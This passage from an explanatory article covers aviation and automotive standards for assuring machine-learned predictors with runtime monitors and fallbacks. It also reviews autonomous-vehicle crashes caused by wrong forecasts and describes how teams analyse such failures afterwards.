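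The worst fallback also had the largest correction, so the system switched to it earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching put this fallback in states it had rarely seen in training, where it behaved unpredictably. A larger margin probably made the system less safe, and this effect could be seen only in complete runs.

A controller that combined all five fallbacks, using whichever currently had the highest corrected estimate, had two violations in 50 runs. That result gives 95% confidence only that the probability of safety is at least about 88%. Certifying 99.9% would take about 3,000 new runs without a violation. The simulated controller received the exact positions and speeds of all the vehicles, so to certify a car that relies on a camera, the team would have to include the camera and its predictor in every run.

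### What aviation standards ask for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is a standard for runtime assurance, written with unmanned aircraft in mind. It divides data into assured data, which is backed by enough evidence, and unassured data, which the monitor and the fallback may not use directly. A learned predictor's output would normally start as unassured.

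An assured component called the input manager must check such data before they reach the monitor or the fallback. It must handle out-of-range values, check whether the data are consistent, and report their accuracy and delay. These checks can miss a constant error, but the standard also allows the input manager to compare redundant measurements.

The standard does not restrict what the untrusted function may read, so a designer could treat the predictor and the verified controller together as one untrusted function, with an independently supplied monitor and fallback around it. The controller's proof would then help reduce the number of interventions, but the safety argument would not depend on it.

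ASTM also requires the designer to determine the system's coverage, which is the set of states that both the monitor and the fallback cover. If the fallback works in fog but the team has only shown that the monitor works in clear weather, fog is outside the coverage, and the system must not operate in it. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. ASTM recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching, but doesn't require them. Monitors that use different methods and inputs are optional, although they are among the best defences against shared failures.

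The process standard for machine learning in aviation is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies' joint committee, explains that under existing standards engineers trace source code back to requirements, which they cannot do directly for a network's learned parameters. The draft adds a development process for the learned part, with requirements for its data and performance, and still calls for a conventional hazard assessment.

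The draft's first issue would cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It would also go no higher than level C on aviation's scale of assurance levels, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. A landing predictor whose errors could directly cause a crash would therefore be outside its scope unless the rest of the design lowered the predictor's required level. An independent monitor and fallback might do this, which makes the evidence for their independence even more important.

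The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A supporting report on reinforcement learning was due in June 2027.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but they are not yet in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published the proposal in November 2025 and closed the consultation in March 2026, but as of September had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

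EASA based this work on an earlier concept paper, in which it asks an applicant to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them and provide evidence that the model performs well on new data. These are close to the requirements for a perception contract and its calibration data. In June 2026, EASA released for consultation a proposed new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

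In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours introducing AI in small steps. It is working through individual applications before setting broader standards, so applicants have to agree with the agency case by case on what evidence is needed.

### The specification for road vehicles

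For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Companies can already use this publicly available specification, but it has not gone through the full process for an international standard. It complements the standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

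Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive safety requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements, manage the data throughout its life, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking performance in operation. For the braking car, the 5 m margin could be turned into a safety requirement that limits the combined distance and speed error. The specification does not set such a limit, and following its process does not show that a predictor meets one.

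### Crashes that began with a wrong prediction

The following crashes show what happens when a controller acts on a bad estimate or forecast. None of the controllers had been formally verified, so the crashes don't show that a proof failed.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, almost the same speed as the braking car's 20 m/s. It was therefore roughly 110 m away when it detected her, more than twice the distance the braking car needs to stop.

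The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and started a new forecast of her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors had detected an obstacle in time, but the controller never received a usable forecast. An input contract could have required the predictor to keep an object's measured motion when its classification changed. A monitor could have made the car slow down when the classification changed repeatedly.

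The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid unnecessary emergency braking, and the car covered most of the remaining distance in that second. The software was designed to warn the operator and slow the car gradually if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigation, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

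The remaining fallback was the human operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. For the safety argument, she was a fallback that the team had neither tested nor effectively monitored.

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus at low speed. The car had detected both sections of the bus before the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software then relied on a forecast of the front section's movement, even though the rear section was visible and slowing down. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. Checking the forecast against the measured distance to the rear section could have revealed the error.

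In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. The first car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The tow truck kept going after the collision, and the second car made the same mistake. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Both cars used the same predictor, so the second copy of the software provided no protection when it met the same unusual object.

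The fallback can also act on a wrong estimate. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Moving out of traffic is often a sensible fallback, but it is safe only if the system has correctly determined that nobody is under the car.

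Similar failures continued in 2025. In April, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas predicted that a car entering from the side would keep moving. The car stopped, and the robotaxi could not brake in time. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. In May, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because those running earlier software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. These barriers are common on roads but easy to leave out of a list of test environments.

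### After a failure

After a failure, the team first has to find out which assumption was false. In the Tempe crash, a larger error bound on the pedestrian's current position would have made little difference, because the forecast of where she was going was wrong. The team also has to find out why the monitor and the fallback did not prevent the harm, since repairing the predictor would not fix those faults.

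The team should put a failure found in service into a separate set of tests that every new version has to pass, rather than simply adding it to the calibration data. Suppose a team has 999 calibration runs and adds 20 variations of a crash, all with larger errors than any ordinary run. The 99% bound is then the tenth largest error, which comes from one of the added cases. This bound is cautious, but it no longer describes the error on a random run, and it may leave the controller with no allowed action.

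Showing that a repair worked also takes data. If a failure used to happen about once every 100,000 miles, the fleet must drive about 300,000 miles without one before the team can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. In late 2025, the Austin, Texas, school district reported that Waymo cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall. For something as rare as a pickup truck being towed backwards, the fleet may never gather enough miles, so the team has to recreate the situation and vary its details.

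After changing the predictor, the team has to repeat the error measurements, the joint tests with the monitor and the runs of the complete system. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping interface contracts under version control and updating them along with the model, its data and the evidence from operation. They also want a component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a possibly wrong label. Under that rule, Uber's predictor could have reported an unknown object moving towards the car's lane, and the controller could have slowed the car without first receiving a label such as "bicycle".

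Crashes are too rare to be the main source of information. If the predictor breaks its contract once in 1,000 runs and the system crashes once in 100,000, 30,000 runs will probably contain no crash but about 30 contract violations. The team can often find the violations afterwards in recordings, because later images show how far away an obstacle was and where a pedestrian actually went.
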